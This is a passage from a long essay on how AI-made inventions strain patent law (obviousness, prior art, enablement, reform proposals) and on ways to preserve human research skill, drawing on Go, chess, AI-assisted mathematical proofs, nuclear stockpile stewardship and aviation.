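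Ryan Abbott, a law professor who argued Thaler's appeal, thinks that AI will raise this standard until hardly anything can meet it. He set out the argument in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019):

1. Courts should judge obviousness by what an ordinary practitioner could do with the tools that are usual in the field.
2. As AI that can invent becomes a usual tool, the ordinary practitioner becomes a person equipped with it, and eventually the machine itself sets the standard.
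3. Such machines can draw on far more earlier work than a person can, including work from distant fields.
4. As they improve, more and more inventions will be obvious to them, until almost everything is.

The first step is fairly uncontroversial, since nobody would judge a modern engineer by what engineers could do without computers. Abbott's argument also makes his support for Thaler less radical than it looks, because he would allow patents on machine inventions but expects them to become very hard to get.

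One difficulty is testing whether AI would have made an invention obvious. A court could give the problem to a standard model and see whether it reproduces the invention. But if the model was trained after the application, its training data may include the invention, so the court would need an older version, which the supplier may have withdrawn. Models also give different answers to the same problem. Suppose the invention is a molecule that a model produces in 2 per cent of runs. A chemist who runs the model once will almost certainly miss the molecule, while one who runs it 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The court would have to decide how much computing an ordinary chemist would have bought, and whether that chemist would have recognised the right answer among the wrong ones.

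The average practitioner also lacks access to the most powerful models. OpenAI, for example, produced its October mathematics papers with a model it had not released. Abbott's standard would therefore lag behind what the leading companies can do, and they could patent inventions that would become obvious to everyone else a year later.

The argument is weakest where experiments are slow. An AI can propose a molecule without giving chemists much reason to expect it to be safe and effective in people, and US courts generally require a reasonable expectation of success before they call an invention obvious. Even if the molecule were obvious, somebody would have to pay for trials that can take a decade. Without a patent, a rival could copy the drug as soon as the trials succeeded. Governments could reward the trials instead of the invention. American law already stops generic drugmakers from relying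 on a new drug's trial data for about five years, and Congress could lengthen that period.

Abbott's prediction also depends on patent offices and courts changing how they define the ordinary practitioner. In April 2024, the USPTO asked the public how AI should affect that definition. If the office keeps it unchanged while inventors use AI, the opposite could happen, and companies could patent thousands of routine machine results because an unaided person would not have thought of them.

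### Publishing everything a machine can list

Earlier public knowledge, which lawyers call prior art, can prevent a patent even if the inventor never saw it. Someone could therefore use AI to publish huge numbers of possible inventions, to keep them free for everyone or to block a competitor. In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben started All Prior Art, which automatically recombined text from American patents into millions of descriptions and put them online.

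Most of these descriptions are close to gibberish and probably block no patents. To show that an invention is not new, a document must describe that specific invention and enable a skilled person to make it. An interested person must also be able to find the document with reasonable effort. A file of a billion molecules might fail that test if no search tool covered it.

A computer can list possible molecules with little effort. In 2012 Jean-Louis Reymond's group at the University of Bern used one to list 166 billion small molecules. The list doesn't explain how to make any of them, but AI can now suggest a recipe for each. American patent examiners can presume that what a published document describes will work, and the applicant then has to show that it doesn't. If millions of machine-written recipes were online, applicants might have to spend time and money discrediting some of them.

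It isn't settled whether text that no person wrote or read should count as prior art, a question the USPTO asked about in 2024. The argument for counting it is that the public already has the information, whoever or whatever produced it. Against this, nobody benefits from a molecule on line 80 million of a file until someone discovers what it does, and that person may need a patent to fund testing.

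Even if a complete list of molecules were published, a company could still patent a new use for a known compound, as it might for adalimumab in Castleman's disease. Such patents are harder to enforce, because rivals can still sell the compound for other uses. There seems to be no reported case yet in which a mass of machine-made disclosures defeated an important patent.

### Teaching an invention that nobody understands

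A patent application must enable a skilled reader to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. The more an applicant claims, the more the application must enable, as the Supreme Court explained in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Both companies sold antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen's patents gave the exact sequences of 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that binds to certain parts of the protein and blocks it, which could be millions. To find the others, readers could make and test new candidates, or alter the known antibodies and test those. The court held unanimously that this amounted to "little more than two research assignments".

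An applicant doesn't have to understand how or why an invention works, as the Federal Circuit confirmed in *Newman v. Quigg* (1989). Bayer obtained an American patent on aspirin in 1900, and John Vane didn't work out the main way it relieves pain until 1971. Someone who gets a molecule from an AI can therefore disclose it adequately by giving its structure, a way to make it and evidence of what it does.

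Lack of understanding causes more trouble when the applicant wants to claim more than one example. Suppose an AI returns a catalyst of seven metals in exact proportions. An applicant who doesn't know which metals matter can safely claim little beyond that recipe, and a rival might avoid the patent by changing one metal. The recipe might also omit something essential, as the Fogbank records did because nobody knew that an impurity mattered.

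AI could also help applicants support broad claims. If a standard model could reliably predict which antibodies block PCSK9, finding the rest of Amgen's class would be a routine calculation, and 26 examples might be enough to enable the claim. But the same model would also make the antibodies easier to discover, so the class might be obvious. An applicant can't consistently assume that the reader has such a model when arguing enablement but lacks it when arguing that the class isn't obvious.

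Telling readers to ask the same AI model would be poor disclosure, because the supplier might withdraw the model and its answer might change between runs. Patent law has solved a similar problem for microorganisms. When words can't adequately describe one, applicants can deposit a sample under a 1977 treaty, and others can obtain it. A patent office could similarly require applicants to deposit a model's weights where the invention depends on them, though AI companies would probably resist.

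AI already helps write patent applications. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often preferred AI-drafted applications to human ones. AI drafting may make patents easier to read, but it could also add convincing detail that nobody has tested. American law allows applicants to describe experiments they have not done, as long as they don't present them as completed, and a model can write hundreds of these descriptions.

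Inventors have never had to explain in a patent how they arrived at the idea. Competitors could sometimes find out by hiring the inventor or talking to them at a conference. When the idea came from an AI, the named inventor may know no more about its origin than the patent's readers do.

### Patents or secrets

If companies can't be sure their patents will stand, they may keep inventions secret instead. Goldstein and Holman predict that this will happen in drug research, leaving other scientists with less to build on. They concede that drug companies can't keep everything secret, because regulators require disclosure before approving a medicine.

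Secrecy is also a bad way to protect a pill. A competitor can buy one and have a laboratory identify the active molecule, and then only a patent or a regulator prevents copying. Secrecy works better for things customers never see, such as a manufacturing process, a training method or a record of failed experiments. When Wesley Cohen and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American industrial laboratories in 1994, manufacturers generally rated secrecy and being first to market as more effective than patents, though drug makers were one of the exceptions. So any shift toward secrecy caused by AI would add to a preference many firms already had.

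AI could also make secrets less valuable. The owner of a trade secret can sue someone who steals it, but not someone who discovers the same thing independently. If a rival can ask a similar model the same question, a secret that once lasted ten years might last six months, and the rival might patent it. That would push companies back towards filing patents early, despite doubts about inventorship. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and no one seems to have measured either for AI-made inventions.

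### Proposals for reform

Goldstein and Holman want Congress to let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor. They would replace "individual" in the definition of an inventor with "inventive entity" and abolish the inventor's oath. A company could then say truthfully that an AI designed its molecule, and nobody could attack the patent for naming the wrong people. They think the Constitution allows this, although it lets Congress secure rights to "Inventors" and no court has decided whether that word can include machines.

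*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) also favours treating AI and human contributions alike, because a modern AI can functionally conceive an invention, meaning that it can produce a new and useful solution that would qualify for a patent if a person had thought of it. One objection is that a machine needs no reward for inventing. Supporters can answer that the people who pay for the computing and the trials do need one. Ownership would be harder to settle. If a hospital uses a company's model to design a drug, both might claim the result, and ownership would depend on their contract.

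A simpler change would stop courts from cancelling a patent on the ground that an AI did some of the conceiving. Goldstein and Holman considered this and rejected it because it could tempt people who had invented nothing to exaggerate their part. The objection is fair, but the present system already creates the same temptation.

Xie (2023), in *AI Inventorship*, raises the possibility of a separate kind of right for machine inventions, which Alexandra George and Toby Walsh had proposed in *Nature* the year before. Such a right could be shorter than a patent, because people hardly need a 20-year monopoly to encourage them to produce an idea that costs a few hundred dollars of computing. But if a drug takes ten years to test, a ten-year right that starts with the application would expire just as sales begin. The right could instead start when regulators approve the drug, or its length could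 depend on the cost of testing. Applicants would also have a strong reason to hide the AI's role if admitting it halved their protection.

Others would give no protection when no person made a real contribution. The USPTO defended this in 2024 as a way to avoid "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". Anyone could use the inventions freely, and companies would still profit from selling models and from reaching the market first. This works well for inventions that are cheap to develop and easy to test, but badly for drugs unless governments find another way to pay for trials. It also depends on applicants being honest about who did the inventing.

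The last option is to leave the law unchanged and let courts deal with cases as they arise. The main argument for this is that most of the predicted harm has not yet appeared. In 2026 Goldstein and Holman could not cite a patent that a court had cancelled because an AI conceived the invention, and they gave no figures for their forecasts of more secrecy and less investment. One of their examples is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that reached Phase II trials despite the legal uncertainty. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both its target and the molecule.

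*Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports figures from the data company IFI CLAIMS. These figures count patents on AI technology, so they don't show how many inventions AI made. They include a patent on a chatbot even if people designed every part of it, but may leave out a patent on an antibiotic designed by AI. Patent offices can't easily count inventions made by AI, because applicants don't have to disclose that AI made them.

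Waiting is risky because the first important ruling might concern a drug that a company has already spent a billion dollars developing. Shchetynin and colleagues suggest creating test cases from inventions that represent different ways of working with AI. An applicant could file for a patent on an invention that was cheap to develop, disclose exactly what the person and the AI each did, and appeal if the patent office refused. In the United States, that would work only if an examiner questioned the named inventor, which the 2025 guidance makes less likely.

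## Ways to keep human research ability

Two approaches might keep researchers in practice, which no change to patent law would do. People can study what machines discover to get better themselves, or they can keep doing some work without machines in case they ever have to. Game players, navies and airlines have more experience with these approaches than scientists do.

### What Go players learned from machines

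In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from the openings of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move KataGo rated best. Human play improved very little over the first 66 years, then improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

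Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if it produced a sequence that no earlier game in their records contained. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on their quality index than other moves. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, but the roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from the program's choice also improved. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 got better too. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, a situation that memorisation would not have prepared them for.

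There was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes may have contributed. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if 66 nearly flat years had ended just then for some other reason.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go players had to work out for themselves what the machines were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people directly. AlphaZero had learned chess entirely from games against itself.

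AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers searched these lists for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. It also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI agent could learn it and choose better moves as a result. They then turned the remaining patterns into puzzles for four of the world's best grandmasters.

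In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose.

The study had only four players, and all of them saw AlphaZero's moves, so nobody can tell how much they would have improved through practice alone. Players who agree with AlphaZero more often also don't necessarily win more games. But the study does show that very strong players can learn some of a machine's ideas from examples, without an explanation in words. Schut and colleagues chose players of this strength partly because they might be just able to grasp the ideas. A beginner would probably learn much less, as junior patent lawyers did from AI drafts.

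### Do games mislead?

A Go player makes many decisions in every game, and a program can score each one within seconds. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas are easier to check there than in science or medicine. Mathematics is closer to chess than most research is, since it has fixed rules and the proof checker Lean can quickly check a proof. But no program can score the decision to spend two years on one problem instead of another.

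Tournament rules may matter even more than fast feedback. Professional Go players are not allowed to consult a program during a game, so they have to remember what they learn, and they win prizes for doing so. A mathematician, by contrast, can ask the model again whenever a problem comes up. The Go results therefore show how much people can learn from machines when their living depends on it. Research institutions would have to create similar occasions, such as oral examinations, where only unaided ability counts.

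### Explaining the Jacobian counterexample

Mathematicians have had some success learning from AI results. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It said that if different inputs always give different outputs close enough to any given input, the map must be reversible everywhere. The counterexample that AI found in July 2026 sends three inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0).

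For the map to be reversible near every input, more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel, which looks like an extraordinary coincidence. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains most of it by building the map from the familiar operation of multiplying polynomials.

There are three ways to get (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) by multiplying a linear factor by a quadratic one, because the linear factor could be x − 1, x − 2 or x − 3. But if we know that the linear factor was close to x − 1, we can identify it even after a small change to the product, because only one of the three roots will be near 1. The map from factors to product is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as the counterexample requires.

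The remaining difficulty is that the pairs of factors form a curved space, whereas the conjecture is about ordinary space. Tao shows that a certain three-dimensional slice of the curved space can be straightened out using polynomials. He proves this with a page or so of algebra but admits that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. He also uses estimates from analysis, which he knows better, instead of the standard methods of algebraic geometry. Restating a result in the language of one's own field is a good way to learn it, and it helps others in that field understand it.

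In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the counterexample, but not the numbers in front of them. Tao's construction also produces those numbers. Someone who understands it can experiment, for example by multiplying factors of other degrees, while someone with only the formula can do little but check it.

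Weinreich objects that Tao had help from an AI chatbot, but that hardly matters to readers who can now reconstruct the example themselves.

### Shortening the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been much harder to learn from. Volunteers first tried to shorten its 17 million lines of Lean by deleting anything the final theorem did not use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this removed at most about 8 per cent and that the trimmed version never compiled.

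Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the proof with Claude instead. Their compact edition, released on 25 November, has about 76,000 lines. Their 300,000-line edition is longer because they wrote it for human readers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirms that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original and that six kernels accepted it. An ordinary computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two, while the original takes 21 hours on a powerful server.

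Jay estimates that the compact proof would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. The same calculation gives about 310 pages if the original is 60,000 pages long, as Landymore reports. Neither estimate is reliable, because the rewritten code packs more into each line, but a specialist could read a proof of either length.

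*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how large certain sums over the primes can grow. A zero to the right of the critical line would conflict with that limit, so there are none. Since zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs on either side of it, there are none on the left either.

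Almost all the difficulty is in the estimate. Rubinstein's 265-page guide works through the simplest case in full. For the general case, it reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reader can follow how the proof ends but has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

Mathematicians clearly want to learn more about the proof. Hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. The proof became much shorter within five days, so his estimate may be too pessimistic, although code can become shorter without anyone understanding it better.

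There may also be fewer new ideas to find than people hope. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. Zador says he is not a mathematician, and the comparison is speculative. Schut and colleagues draw a similar distinction between machines that win through computing power and machines that encode knowledge people lack, and people can learn much only from the second kind. The rewrite is mildly encouraging because it shortened the proof more than two hundredfold. The original must therefore have contained a lot of repetition, which often reflects a general idea.

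Mathematicians could use the teachability test from the chess study to decide which AI proofs deserve their time. They could give a weaker model an explanation of a proof and check whether the model then solves related problems it had failed before. The test would be only a rough filter, because a model may learn from an explanation that would baffle a person, but it would help with the 722 papers from October that mathematicians have yet to absorb.

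### Weapon designers without weapons tests

Studying finished proofs gives people little practice in finding new ones. Some institutions therefore pay people to stay competent at work they have stopped doing or that machines now do.

The most expensive example is the American nuclear stockpile stewardship programme. During the Cold War, new weapon designers learned by helping to design a device and then exploding it in Nevada. Each round of design and testing could take three to five years and involve hundreds of people, and several rounds overlapped at any time. The last test was on 23 September 1992, after which the Department of Energy had to find another way to assure the government each year that the weapons would work. Under stewardship, which it adopted in 1995, scientists rely on computer simulation, smaller experiments, inspections of ageing weapons and data from old tests. A large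 part of the programme is keeping people who can judge a weapon.

The anthropologist Laura McNamara spent several years among the weapon scientists at Los Alamos. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), she puts the cost of stewardship at several billion dollars a year. The laboratories scanned documents, filmed veterans talking about their work and set up courses. One course for new designers at Los Alamos lasted two years and ended with a thesis they had to defend before senior designers.

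The designers doubted that this could replace testing. In *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), one of them says, "We're not designers anymore. We are assessors." Another, whom McNamara calls Robert, pointed out that weapon designers had never had an equivalent of the bar exam because nuclear tests showed who was good. He called the annual certification of the weapons "a paper exercise" and asked who would certify the experts' replacements.

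McNamara is sceptical about archives too. A memo written for a particular test made sense to the people preparing that test but may mean little to anyone else. She watched a retired scientist add notes to data from the 1980s because a newcomer would not know which factors had distorted it. "This is all in my head," he told her. She thinks the two-year course did more good, since newcomers heard senior designers describe their failures as well as their successes and came to see themselves as part of the same community.

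Recruitment was another problem. People are reluctant to build a career on a skill that their employer keeps only in case it is needed again. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. Some of those who stayed joked that they were dinosaurs. Generous funding for stewardship later helped the laboratory recruit again, but much less in the groups that had measured underground explosions, whose work had mostly ended.

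By 2006 many of the most experienced designers had gone, yet nobody had openly challenged the weapons' credibility. McNamara describes the programmes as remarkably healthy. But she was writing for Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, and nobody had fully tested the new experts' judgment. Stewardship is therefore good evidence that a rich government can keep a community of experts together, but weaker evidence that it can preserve everything they knew.

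### Sextants and hand-flying

Other reserves of skill cost much less to maintain. The US Naval Academy dropped its requirement to learn celestial navigation in 1998, when GPS seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, mainly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. Officers learn to measure the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant and calculate the ship's position from tables. The result is accurate to a mile or two, which is far worse than GPS but good enough to cross an ocean.

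The Navy could restore celestial navigation easily because textbooks describe it completely and merchant officers still had to learn it for their licences. Few research skills are so well documented. But the example also shows that a human reserve can be less capable than the machine, as long as it can keep work going without it.

Airlines can keep pilots in practice on flights they are already making. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low, after an analysis found an increase in handling errors. The advice was not binding, and in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually.

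Hand-flying may also exercise the wrong skill, since the pilots Casner studied had more trouble with the mental side of flying than with steering. A pilot who steers by hand while a computer shows where to go gets no practice at working out the route. The agency's 2022 guidance also covers monitoring the aircraft and managing its automation. Researchers could make a similar mistake by writing out proofs by hand after a model has chosen the approach.

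### When a model disappears

A supplier or a government can cut off access to a model with little warning. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

A nineteen-day interruption is a weak argument for keeping human experts in reserve. Most research can wait that long, and a laboratory in a hurry could switch to another company's model. It could also keep a copy of an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw. Open-weight models are usually somewhat less capable than the best models, but keeping one is much cheaper than keeping people in practice for years, and it would replace far more of the lost work.

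Human skill matters more in rarer or longer emergencies. A government might restrict every leading model at once, or researchers might discover that several models share a flaw and have to recheck years of results. Backup models trained on similar data could have the same flaw. People also need some of these skills in everyday work, to notice a bad result or to continue with a problem that no model can solve. A department can more easily justify the cost of keeping skills that benefit it every week than skills it needs only in an emergency.

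### Tools that leave people some of the work

People might not need to put AI aside so often if the tools encouraged them to think. The usual approach is to make a model give hints and withhold answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes that ask guiding questions, and the hint-giving tutor in Turkey avoided most of the harm that ordinary GPT-4 did to exam scores. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system. Students who want the answer can also open another chatbot.

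Maier and colleagues tried leaving the answers available and making people more aware of how they used them. They recruited 704 people to practise fractions online. Most had an AI assistant that offered guidance first and a complete answer on request. Between problems, some saw a message that described how much help they had asked for, explained what this meant for their learning and prompted them to consider whether they understood the method. Others earned more points for working more independently. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A third group got both the messages and the points.

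The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer, and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50 per cent. If half the people in a group would otherwise have asked for the answer, an effect of this size would reduce that share to about a third. A score of 60 per cent on the test would rise to about 69 per cent. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

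This is encouraging because the messages are easy to add and take nothing away from the user. But working with fractions is very different from doing research, and people may start to ignore such messages after a few weeks. Awareness also helps people who rely on AI by accident more than those who have decided to. A researcher racing a rival group, for example, may know they are leaving all the thinking to the model and carry on anyway.

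### Choosing which skills to keep

No institution can keep every research skill. A skill is more worth preserving if it takes years to rebuild and people need it to direct or check AI.

| Skill | Case for keeping it | How to practise | How to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems and approaches | Strong: slow to learn, and people still set the goals | Write down a choice and the reasons before asking a model | Compare these notes with what later worked |
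| Spotting errors and badly stated theorems | Strong: useful whenever people rely on AI results | Judge a result before seeing a model's opinion | Plant known errors |
| Finding a proof or designing an experiment | Moderate: useful if access fails or models get stuck | Set aside regular time without AI | Set problems whose solutions are unpublished |
| Routine coding and calculation | Weak for experts, stronger for students | Have students make the first attempt | Short practical exams |

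These skills overlap. Someone who never looks for proofs may gradually lose the sense of which approaches are promising, so a department should be careful about giving up the skill in the third row to save money for the one in the first.

### Who would pay

The Department of Energy pays for weapon designers because nobody else can, and the Navy trains its own officers. The benefits of maintaining research skills are spread much more widely. If one university keeps its mathematicians in practice, every other university can ask them for help, so each has a reason to leave the expense to someone else. This is a good argument for public funding. Companies that depend on a single AI supplier should also be willing to pay for some protection of their own.

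If a department of 50 researchers sets aside half a day a week for work without AI, that takes a tenth of everyone's time, the equivalent of five full salaries. The department will give up more results as AI improves, because researchers could get more done in those hours with a model's help.

The department could instead hire five people who never use AI. Weinreich similarly asks departments to reserve posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotion decisions. Each of the five specialists would get much more practice than any of fifty people working half a day each. But the specialists might end up like the "dinosaurs" at Los Alamos, with few students and little influence, and the skill would be at risk whenever one of them left. Spreading the practice across the department also maintains the skills of the people who direct AI every day. A large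 field could give everyone protected time and also create a few specialist posts in areas where a loss would be hard to reverse.

Funding alone will not preserve human research ability if young people see no future in research. Weinreich reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, had stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career. Funders could help by promising positions that last well beyond a doctorate.

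### Testing the reserve

An institution also needs to find out whether the practice is working. Suitable test problems are hard to find, because people can look up published results and nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem will be. A department could instead test people on results that colleagues elsewhere have proved but not yet released. An AI system called Danus was tested this way in the summer of 2026, when the mathematician Ronnie Cheng held back a finished paper while Danus tried the same problem. Danus found an equivalent proof without having seen Cheng's.

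If 20 researchers each tried four such problems a year, the department would have 80 attempts to compare with the previous year's. A fall in the success rate from 50 to 30 per cent would probably stand out, but a fall from 50 to 40 could easily be chance. Several departments would have to pool their results to detect a slow decline. They would also need problems of similar difficulty each year, and the researchers would need to know that they would not lose their jobs over a poor score.

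A department could also switch off its models for a week and record what stops. This would quickly show which tasks nobody can do any more and which merely take longer, though it would not measure anyone's skill precisely. The department should warn anyone running an experiment that can't safely be interrupted.

Mathematicians can answer part of Robert's question about who will certify the experts. If someone finds a proof without AI, Lean can confirm that it is correct even if every older expert has retired. Departments will still need people to judge whether the problem was worth solving. Those people should be ones whose past choices of problems have turned out well, so departments should start recording those choices now.
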